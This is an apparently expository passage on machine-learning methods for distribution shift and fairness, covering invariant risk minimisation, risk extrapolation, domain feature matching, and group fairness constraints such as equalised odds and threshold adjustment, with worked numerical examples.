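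Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. On the fitted line, the rate falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest, which is 18,000 times bigger. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so some of the apparent effect of data may be due to model size. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Its carefully selected training set was less than a hundredth the size of those used for some slightly less robust models.

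These attacks don't search for the change that most harms a particular model, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial risk. For that, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adversarially trained networks became more robust with more parameters and synthetic images, up to a ceiling near 90%. The ceiling exists partly because people also misclassify some attacked images. The original label may no longer be right for such an image, even though the change is much smaller than the distances Yang and colleagues measured between images of different classes.

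Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three networks on images with geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours.

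## Can a model be trained to use only relationships that hold in every environment?

Worst-case objectives guard against a set of shifts that someone has to choose in advance. Training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, can also show which relationships change between them. A model that used only the stable relationships might work in a new environment, even one far outside the training range.

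### Causes and effects of the label

The idea comes from causal inference. The relation between a quantity and its causes normally stays fixed when other parts of the system change, while the relation between the quantity and its effects can break. *Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates this with three variables. They could stand for a shop's advertising $X_1$, its sales $Y$ and its restocking orders $X_2$, each measured as a difference from its average:

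$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction of sales from advertising alone is $X_1$ in both. The best prediction from both variables gives restocking a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other.

If the environments are equally large, ERM on the pooled data gives restocking a weight of 0.94 and advertising a weight of 0.06. The resulting rule has a mean squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for a rule that uses advertising alone, so including restocking greatly reduces the error as long as nothing changes. But if a strike held orders at their average level, so that $X_2 = 0$ whatever the sales, then with $\sigma^2 = 15$ the ERM rule's error would rise to 28, while the advertising rule's would stay at 15. Other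 disruptions to orders could make the ERM rule's error arbitrarily large. Group DRO doesn't help, because it too minimises a weighted average of the training risks and so relies on restocking.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this stability to find causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of input variables that predict the label equally well in every environment. It fits a regression on each set and checks whether the errors have the same distribution everywhere. If nothing has interfered with the label directly, the set of true causes passes this check with high probability.

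The method is hard to apply to images. The number of sets of variables doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million sets, and single pixels are not plausible causes of a label. The method would also reject the advertising rule, because the noise in sales differs between the environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns the variables instead of choosing among given ones. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$, the objective has two levels:

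$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be optimal in every training environment. For squared loss and cross-entropy, this means that the average label for given features must be the same in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour fails this condition because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both.

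Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem for each environment inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier is just multiplication by $w = 1$:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi) + \gamma\left\lVert \nabla_{w}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

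The gradient is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk in that environment. When $\gamma = 0$, the penalty disappears and the objective is ERM on the pooled data, with each environment weighted equally.

If labels, shapes and colours are coded as $-1$ or $1$ and the loss is half the squared error, a model that outputs $c$ times the colour has a gradient of $c(c-0.6)$ in one environment and $c(c-0.8)$ in the other. Only $c = 0$ makes both gradients zero. A model that outputs $c$ times the shape has a gradient of $c(c-0.5)$ in both environments, so $c = 0.5$ removes the penalty.

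On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 66.9% test accuracy, against 17.1% for ERM, but its training accuracy was only 70.8%. This comparison favours IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM overall. But the IRM network that scored best on the training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero, so the training environments alone would not have identified good settings.

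### Matching features across domains

An older approach requires the features themselves to have the same distribution in every domain. In domain-adversarial training, an additional classifier $g$ learns to identify an example's domain from its features, while the representation learns to make this difficult:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_g\ \sum_e \left[R_e(w\circ\Phi) - \alpha\,D_e(g\circ\Phi)\right],$$

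where $D_e$ is the loss of the domain classifier on examples from domain $e$. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, instead compares the covariance matrices $C_e$ of the features:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) + \alpha\sum_{e<e'}\lVert C_e - C_{e'}\rVert_F^2.$$

The last term adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries of the matrices. In both methods, $\alpha = 0$ gives ERM.

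The usual justification for matching features across two domains is the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, because matching shrinks its divergence term. But the bound also contains $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains, and matching can raise $\lambda$. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people often treat $\lambda$ as a constant, although it depends on the representation.

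Feature matching assumes that the useful features are equally common in every domain, which is false when class proportions differ. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have a disease and 90% of those at another do, while the disease looks the same at both. If the features have the same distribution at the two hospitals, so do the predictions. A model that is perfect at the first hospital must then diagnose the disease in half of the patients at the second, so it can be right about at most 60% of the patients there. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions but give the limit as 20%, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) A model trained with ERM on the first hospital's data could have been perfect at both. CORAL has the same problem, because a feature that equals 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones has a variance of 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.09 at the second.

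Matching the features separately within each class avoids this problem but assumes that each class has the same composition in every domain. For example, label 1 might cover the digits 5 to 9, with mostly fives in one domain and mostly nines in another. This method then penalises features that distinguish fives from nines, even though the rule that connects digits to labels is the same in both domains.

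Making features alike across the training domains also doesn't ensure that they will be alike in new ones. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested this by training classifiers to identify the domain from a finished model's features. On Colored MNIST, for most methods, the classifiers couldn't tell the training domains apart but could still distinguish the test domain. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the features became more alike across all domains but less useful for classifying images from new hospitals. They conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new domains.

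### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, compare only the risks. If a model does better in some training domains than in others, it may be relying on something that varies, and the difference may be larger in a new domain. Their simplest method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across $m$ domains:

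$$\min_f\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\right).$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, and increasing $\beta$ gives more weight to equalising the risks relative to lowering them. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A classifier that uses shape has an error rate of 25% in both. With the 0–1 loss, the shape classifier therefore has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 40.

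A related method extends Group DRO by allowing negative weights on domains. If two domains have risks of 0.1 and 0.3, Group DRO minimises the larger one. With weights of $-1$ and $2$, the objective is instead $2\times 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.5$, the risk in an imagined domain that is as far beyond the second as the second is from the first. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports Krueger and colleagues' argument that equalising risks also protects against covariate shift, where IRM can fail.

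V-REx assumes that the right model has the same risk everywhere, which is false if some domains are noisier than others. In the sales example, predicting that sales equal restocking orders gives a mean squared error of 1 in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The advertising rule has errors of 10 and 20. The restocking rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective for every value of $\beta$, although it would fail during a strike. The IRM penalty can detect the problem, because the best multiple of restocking orders is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other, whereas the rule uses 1.

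Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) note in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They replace the variance with its square root, and provide a theoretical analysis and a way to choose the penalty weight. Their method still penalises unequal risks, so it also prefers the restocking rule.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear representation that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied environments is invariant across every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper condition for a model in which stable and spurious features both have Gaussian noise around a mean that depends on the label. If the observations are linear in these features, IRM finds the best stable classifier only if there are more training environments than spurious features.

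IRM can still use spurious features if the training environments don't rule them out. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and two spurious features average 3 and 1 times the label in one training environment and 1 and 3 times the label in the other. The noise is the same in both. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between the environments, but their total averages 4 times the label in both, so the best classifier gives the total the same weight. The total satisfies the IRM constraint and lowers the risk, so IRM will use it. If both features average $-2$ times the label in a new environment, the total points to the wrong label. A third training environment in which both features averaged 1 times the label would have ruled out this total and every other combination of the two.

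Images may have thousands of spurious features, and few datasets have that many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a classifier that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the best stable classifier.

The requirement may be less strict for other problems. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two or three environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments with finitely many possible inputs and labels, whose probabilities are an analytic function of a parameter (one that a power series describes around every point). They prove that almost any two training environments are then enough for the ideal IRM objective to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. With infinitely many inputs, their result needs a continuous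 range of training environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the parameter, even such a range may not be enough, because the relationship can change just outside it.

### Failure far from the training data

In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that appears invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. For each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. The model uses only stable features inside these balls and all features outside them, as ERM would.

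In high dimensions, very few training examples fall outside the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times the typical squared distance of an example from the mean, fewer than one example in ten trillion falls outside, by the theorem's bound. The IRM penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. But if the mean in a new environment is far enough from all the training means, nearly every test example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are also strongly reversed, the error can exceed 97%. The same construction works against V-REx and similar objectives.

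This theorem shows that the objective permits such a model, but not that gradient descent would find one. A network might instead extend the stable rule beyond the balls because that is simpler, but that would be due to the network and the training procedure, since the penalty can't distinguish the two models.

### The gap between the ideal and the practical objective

Kamath and colleagues raise an objection that applies to much simpler problems and that more data would not remove. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, while the ideal objective requires the average label for each feature value to be the same in every environment. In their example, shape predicts the label 90% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but 10% at test. The table gives each method's test loss and its output, on a scale from −1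 to 1, when shape indicates label 1. "Practical IRM" is IRMv1 with an infinitely large penalty weight.

| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. In the first training environment, the true average label is 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.38 when they don't. The model's output is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one. The two errors cancel in the gradient, and they also cancel in the second environment. Increasing the penalty weight from zero moves the solution steadily from ERM towards this worse model. Adding training environments doesn't help if colour is right more than 72% of the time in each.

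When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse, but it no longer had the advantage it had shown on the original dataset.

Sampling noise causes another problem, because relationships that are identical in two distributions are almost never identical in samples drawn from them. In a different two-cue example, Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point, and a model trained using practical IRM with an infinite penalty then output zero for every input. A finite penalty can tolerate such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose its weight.

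Even the ideal IRM objective can select the wrong model when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that each have a stable relation to the label. The second feature varies more in some environments than in others, and is more informative where it varies more. If the second feature is more informative than the first in every training environment, IRM selects it, even if the first has the lower worst-case loss over all environments.

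### Adding constraints to IRM

Some later methods keep the goal of IRM but change the training procedure. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the two-level problem with a game between environments. Training adjusts each environment's part of a shared ensemble until changing any one part alone would not lower that environment's risk. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of the original algorithm, with much less variation between runs.

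Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, address the finding that IRM can keep spurious features. They train a second representation $\Psi$ to hold domain-specific information, and add two terms to the IRM objective. One rewards accurate predictions from $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ together, so that no useful information is lost. The other penalises statistical dependence between $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ among examples with the same label in the same domain. After training, only $\Phi$ is used for prediction.

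Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that these conditions recover all the causes of the label and nothing else. However, the proof assumes that no representation containing an effect of the label can be invariant. This assumption can fail with two environments, where the total of the two spurious features above is invariant. The total can also satisfy the new conditions when $\Psi$ holds the difference between the two features, because the difference is independent of the total if the features' noise is independent and equally large. So the added terms do not remove the need for varied environments. Salaudeen and Koyejo also mention that their method fails when a representation made up only of effects gives an invariant predictor.

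### Using data from interventions

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, which makes it independent of its usual causes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, argue that IRM fails to use this independence because it treats interventional data as just another environment. Their example is a system that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs. Pneumonia can cause such fluid, so a network may use the fluid to diagnose pneumonia and then fail on patients whose fluid has another cause.

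Let $A$ be the cause and $B$ the effect, and let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the features that the model uses to predict them. In interventional data, where someone has set $B$ independently of $A$, the two sets of features should be independent as well. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{NHSIC}(F_A, F_B) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}}.$$

NHSIC measures statistical dependence and is computed here only on interventional examples. The last term rewards features that carry information about their own label, because features that carried no information would also be independent.

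Sreekumar and Boddeti tested the method on synthetic points arranged in the shape of a windmill, where $A$ determines the blade and $B$ the distance from the centre. The table gives the percentage accuracy in predicting $A$ on interventional test data. "Balanced" means that training draws equally from ordinary and interventional data.

| Interventional share of training data | ERM | ERM, balanced | IRMv1 | Independence | Independence, balanced |
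|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 78.4 |
| 10% | 62.8 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| 50% | 76.9 | 73.7 | 78.2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |

Balancing should make little difference when half the data are already interventional, so the three-point gap between the two ERM results in the last row suggests how noisy the figures are. Most of the gains from the independence term are larger than that, but with only 1% interventional data, the term beats IRMv1 only when combined with balancing.

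The method requires knowing which variable causes which and having data from actual interventions. Both are available in a synthetic dataset, but researchers cannot randomly vary the amount of fluid around a patient's lungs.

### Relationships that only some domains share

Training a model to use only relationships that hold in every environment can discard useful information, even when it succeeds. Colour may help to identify an animal in photographs and paintings but not in pencil sketches. Adding sketches to the training domains then forces an invariant model to ignore colour in photographs and paintings too.

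Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, formalise this for feature matching within classes. Let $Z$ be the features, $D$ the domain, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda\sum_{i<j} I(Z; D \mid Y,\, D\in\{i,j\}).$$

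Each new domain adds penalties that cannot be negative, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. If the matching is exact, the same is true of the information the features carry about the label. Adding domains therefore helps expose spurious features, as in the example with three environments, but it can also remove useful ones.

Nguyen and colleagues showed this on rotated and coloured digits by dividing a fixed amount of training data among more and more domains. CORAL's test accuracy rose, then fell 2.6 points from its peak with a weak penalty and 7.9 points with the strongest one.

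The MESSI method uses a network with six parts called experts. For each input, a router sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction. Training matches the features of a class in two domains only to the extent that the same expert handles that class in both. An expert that handles both photographs and paintings could then still use colour.

They compared versions of this network on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Without any matching, accuracy on unseen domains was 89.1%. Matching all domains lowered it to 87.1%, and matching random subsets lowered it to 87.0%. Matching the subsets that the router selected gave 89.0%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when they added terms that made the router concentrate on a few experts for each input while using every expert across all inputs. Selecting subsets with the router therefore avoided nearly all of the loss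 from matching, but it improved on no matching only when combined with the extra terms.

Training took about 12 times as long as ERM with a standard ResNet-50, mostly because of the matching calculations. The method also depends on the router sending inputs from a new domain to suitable experts, and the router has to learn this from the training domains alone.

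## How are fairness requirements added to risk minimisation?

A large difference in error between groups of people can be objectionable even if the distribution never changes. ERM does nothing to prevent such a difference, because a small group has little effect on the average loss. If 5% of loan applicants belong to a minority, misclassifying 40% of them adds only 2 percentage points to the average error.

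Researchers have defined equal treatment of groups statistically and added that definition to the learning problem. Hiding group membership from the model is not a reliable alternative, because other features, such as a postcode, can reveal it.

### Group fairness definitions

Let $g$ be an applicant's group, let $y=1$ mean that the applicant would repay a loan, and let $f(x)=1$ mean that the model approves the loan. Three definitions of fairness are common. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the second and third.

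| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Formula, for groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The approval rate | $\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=1] = \Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=2]$ |
| Equal opportunity | The approval rate among those who would repay (the true positive rate) | $\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=1, y=1] = \Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=2, y=1]$ |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate and the approval rate among those who would default (the false positive rate) | $\Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=1, y] = \Pr[f(x)=1 \mid g=2, y]$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ |

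Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by approving good applicants in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This could happen without ill intent if the lender has little training data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates.

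Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the minimum error that demographic parity causes when groups have different repayment rates. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that 60% of people in one and 30% in the other would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. If a model instead approves the same fraction $r$ of both groups, its error rates are at least $|0.6 - r|$ and $|0.3 - r|$, because the approval rate within a group can differ from the repayment rate only through errors. These add up to at least 0.3 for any $r$, so the average error is at least 15%, whatever the algorithm or amount of data.

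The bound applies equally to both groups, but the average error gives more weight to the larger one. If the first group makes up 90% of applicants, a model can approve 60% of each group and have an average error of only 3%, even if it makes no errors on the first group and is wrong about 30% of the second.

A model that predicts every outcome correctly satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. But these definitions, like demographic parity, depend only on the joint distribution of groups, outcomes and predictions, so they cannot distinguish between cases where that distribution is the same. Hardt and colleagues construct two such cases. In one, the best score uses a feature, such as an ancestor's profession, that predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between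 the groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but any test based on the joint distribution gives the same result for both.

### ERM with a bound on disparity

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, keep the ERM objective and restrict the models it may choose:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \hat R_n(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\hat R_1^{+}(f) - \hat R_2^{+}(f)\right| \le \hat\epsilon.$$

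Here $\hat R_g^{+}$ is the average loss on the training examples in group $g$ with $y=1$. With the 0–1 loss, the constraint limits the difference in true positive rates between groups, and setting $\hat\epsilon = 0$ requires equal opportunity on the training data. Adding the same condition for $y=0$ gives equalised odds.

The ERM guarantee extends to this problem. Let $B(n)$ be the uniform-convergence bound for $n$ examples, and let $n_g^+$ be the number of positive examples in group $g$. The learner has to set $\hat\epsilon$ slightly above the permitted disparity $\epsilon$, by $B(n_1^+) + B(n_2^+)$, because sampling noise could otherwise exclude the best fair model. With high probability, the chosen model's risk is then within $2B(n)$ of the best fair model's, and its true disparity is at most

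$$\epsilon + 2\left[B(n_1^+) + B(n_2^+)\right].$$

When a group is small, the guarantee on disparity is much weaker than the one on risk. If 5% of 10,000 examples come from a minority and 30% of those are positive, only 150 examples determine the minority's measured true positive rate. The 95% margin of error is then 11 points, even for a single model fixed in advance.

As with Group DRO, requiring equal true positive rates has no effect on a model that fits every training example, because its true positive rate on the training data is already 100% in both groups. Demographic parity still has an effect, because a model that reproduces the labels also reproduces the difference in repayment rates between the groups.

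The problem is hard to solve with the 0–1 loss, so Donini and colleagues replace the loss with convex substitutes. For a linear model with weights $w$, the constraint becomes $|w\cdot u| \le \epsilon$, where $u$ is the difference between the average features of the two groups' positive examples. This limits the gap between the groups' average scores on those examples, but their approval rates may still differ. For example, four applicants who each score 1 have the same average as four who score 7, −1, −1 and −1, but a cutoff at zero approves everyone in the first group and only one person in the second. Donini and colleagues give a condition that practitioners can check on their data to see how good the approximation is.

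### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Their method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over classifiers, $\hat\gamma_k(Q)$ the disparity that constraint $k$ measures, and $\hat c_k$ its limit. The Lagrangian adds the violations to the training error, each multiplied by a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$:

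$$L(Q,\lambda) = \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\left(\hat\gamma_k(Q) - \hat c_k\right).$$

The Lagrangian $L$ defines a game in which one player chooses $Q$ to minimise $L$ and the other chooses the Lagrange multipliers to maximise it. If $Q$ violates a constraint, the second player can increase $L$ by increasing that constraint's multiplier, so the constraints hold approximately at equilibrium.

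The algorithm finds the equilibrium over repeated rounds. In each round, it trains the best classifier for the current penalty weights, then raises the weight of every constraint that this classifier violates and lowers the others. The updates are exponential, like those for the group weights in Group DRO, and the total penalty weight is capped. The final model keeps the classifiers from all rounds and picks one at random for each prediction.

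The training step is weighted classification because, when the penalty's multipliers are fixed, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss from each approval. In the example with repayment rates of 60% and 30%, demographic parity adds $\delta$ to the loss from approving a member of the first group and subtracts $\delta$ for the second. If $\delta = 0.2$, rejecting a first-group applicant who would repay gives a loss 0.8 higher than approving them, while approving one who would not repay gives a loss 1.2 higher than rejecting them. In the second group, these differences are 1.2 for applicants who would repay and 0.8 for those who would not.

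Suppose a perfect classifier exists. It is the best response when $\delta$ is below 1. When $\delta$ is above 1, the best response is to reject everyone in the first group and approve everyone in the second. Neither classifier satisfies parity, but a mixture that uses the perfect classifier with probability 10/13 and the other with probability 3/13 does, approving 46% of each group. Its average error is exactly 15%, the minimum possible.

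Randomisation makes the optimisation tractable and can improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it may give two identical applicants different decisions. To obtain a deterministic classifier, Agarwal and colleagues propose searching over a grid of Lagrange multipliers, the weights on the fairness constraints, which is feasible only with few groups. They prove that the randomised classifier's error approaches that of the best fair one at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate for most model classes, and that the excess disparity shrinks as each group gets larger.

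On four datasets, the method matched or beat earlier methods that altered the training data or adjusted a finished model. Unlike threshold adjustment, it doesn't require data on a person's group at the time of a decision.

### Penalties on dependence

A penalty is often easier to add to neural-network training than a constraint. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2024), in *f-FERM*, minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\, D_\varphi\left(P_{\hat y, g}\,\Vert\,P_{\hat y}\otimes P_g\right),$$

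where $\hat y$ is the prediction. The second term is an $f$-divergence between the actual joint distribution of predictions and groups and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. Applying it separately to each value of $y$ gives equalised odds.

In the two-group example, with the chi-squared divergence and the 0–1 loss, $\lambda = 2.5$ makes it optimal to approve 55% of the first group and 45% of the second. This leaves a gap of 10 points and an average error of 10%. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the gap, but no finite value removes it. A constraint sets the permitted disparity directly, whereas a penalty requires finding the $\lambda$ that produces it.

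The penalty also complicates stochastic gradient descent because it is a nonlinear function of rates over the whole dataset. In a small batch, approval rates differ between groups by chance, so the average penalty over batches does not equal the penalty on the full data, and the gradients are biased. Baharlouei and colleagues rewrite the divergence as a maximum over auxiliary variables, one for each combination of prediction and group. For fixed values of these variables, the objective is a sum over examples. Training takes descent steps on the model's parameters and ascent steps on the auxiliary variables. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that this method converges to a stationary point with any batch size, even one.

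### Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues apply the fairness requirement after training, by choosing a separate cutoff for each group on the model's score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. Lowering a group's cutoff raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, and the possible pairs of rates form the group's ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the method finds the shared true positive rate that minimises the total loss, then picks the point on each group's curve with that rate.

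Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, but the groups' ROC curves may meet only where the lender approves everyone or no one. The lender can reach points below a group's curve by choosing at random between two cutoffs. For example, suppose that a true positive rate of 80% comes with a false positive rate of 10% in one group and 25% in the other. To equalise the odds at a true positive rate of 80%, the lender has to randomise the first group's decisions enough to raise its false positive rate to 25%.

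Hardt and colleagues illustrate the costs of fairness requirements with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. The lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. With a single cutoff for everyone, it earns 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not default are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The lender earns 92.8% of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues regard the lost profit as an incentive to predict better for the groups the lender currently predicts badly, since doing so can recover some of it.

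"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proves that adjusting a finished model can work as well as training for accuracy and fairness together, if the model's score is good enough. If the score is the true probability of repayment given all the inputs, including the group, then some choice of cutoffs, possibly randomised, gives the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds. If the score is close to that probability, the resulting classifier is close to the best. The weighted problems in the reductions method help to explain this. For fixed Lagrange multipliers under demographic parity, the best classifier approves members of the first group whose probability of repayment exceeds $(1+\delta)/2$ and members of the second for whom it exceeds $(1-\delta)/2$. Constrained training therefore also arrives at group-specific cutoffs if the model class is rich enough and can use group membership.

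### Calibration and equal error rates

A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 80%, 80% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score. A lender may want this to hold within each group, so that a score means the same thing for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibration within each group cannot hold together with both equal average scores for the groups' positive members and equal average scores for their negative members. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates (here, repayment rates).

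The two groups with repayment rates of 60% and 30% show why. Suppose that a calibrated score takes only the values 80% and 20%. To produce these repayment rates, two thirds of the first group must have the high score, but only one sixth of the second. If the lender approves everyone with the high score and rejects everyone else, the true positive rates are 89% and 44%, and the false positive rates are 33% and 5%. A given score means the same risk in both groups, but applicants who would repay are half as likely to get a loan if they are in the second group.

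Equalising the error rates can leave approved applicants in one group more likely to repay than those in the other. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, 86% of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 63% in the second. Zhao and Gordon cite a 2017 theorem by Chouldechova that any imperfect yes-or-no classifier with equal error rates must produce such a difference when base rates differ.

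These theorems take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who respond to how the classifier treats them, and finds that adjusting the stakes of classification can remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal repayment rates among those approved. Adjusting the stakes requires control over the consequences of a decision as well as over the model.

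### Levelling down

A fairness constraint limits the difference between groups, and making the better-off group worse off reduces that difference as effectively as helping the other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that enforcing group fairness by default has caused avoidable harm to everyone. Equalised odds led to levelling down in the credit example. Hardt and colleagues note that it "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group", and that it made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

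Minimising the highest group risk is different from requiring equal risk across groups. Suppose one model has errors of 10% and 20% on two groups, and another has errors of 21% on both. A constraint requiring equal errors rules out the first model, although it has lower error on both groups. A worst-group objective selects the first model, because 20% is less than 21%, and allows the gap between the groups to remain.

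Levelling down seems to occur more often with some kinds of data than with others. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that earlier work on images and language typically found it, but that on tabular data the methods moved benefits from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%.

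### Constrained training against adjusted thresholds

Hundreds of papers have proposed improvements on threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors distorted the comparisons with threshold adjustment. First, threshold adjustment usually enforced exact equality, while the newer methods allowed some disparity, which is easier to achieve. Second, the methods started from different underlying models, so a gain might have come from a better model rather than a better way to make it fair.

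They solved the first problem with a linear program that finds the best cutoffs for any permitted violation of equalised odds. For the second, they introduced unprocessing, which chooses group cutoffs for a fairness-trained model based on accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's score would be without the constraint. They then took the score with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cutoffs to match each level of disparity.

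Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models in 11 settings, using American census data and a medical survey. For each census task, they compared 1,000 models from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions method. In every setting, adjusting the most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Training with the reductions method took about ten times as long as training the same kind of model without it.

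On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate score came from a model trained with a fairness method. Such training can therefore produce a better score, perhaps because it uses more computation, but adjusting the cutoffs was still enough to control the disparity. The study covers only tabular data and equalised odds, and adjusting the cutoffs requires knowing each person's group at decision time. Standard methods probably come close to the true probabilities on tabular data, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem requires, but they may not do so on images and text.

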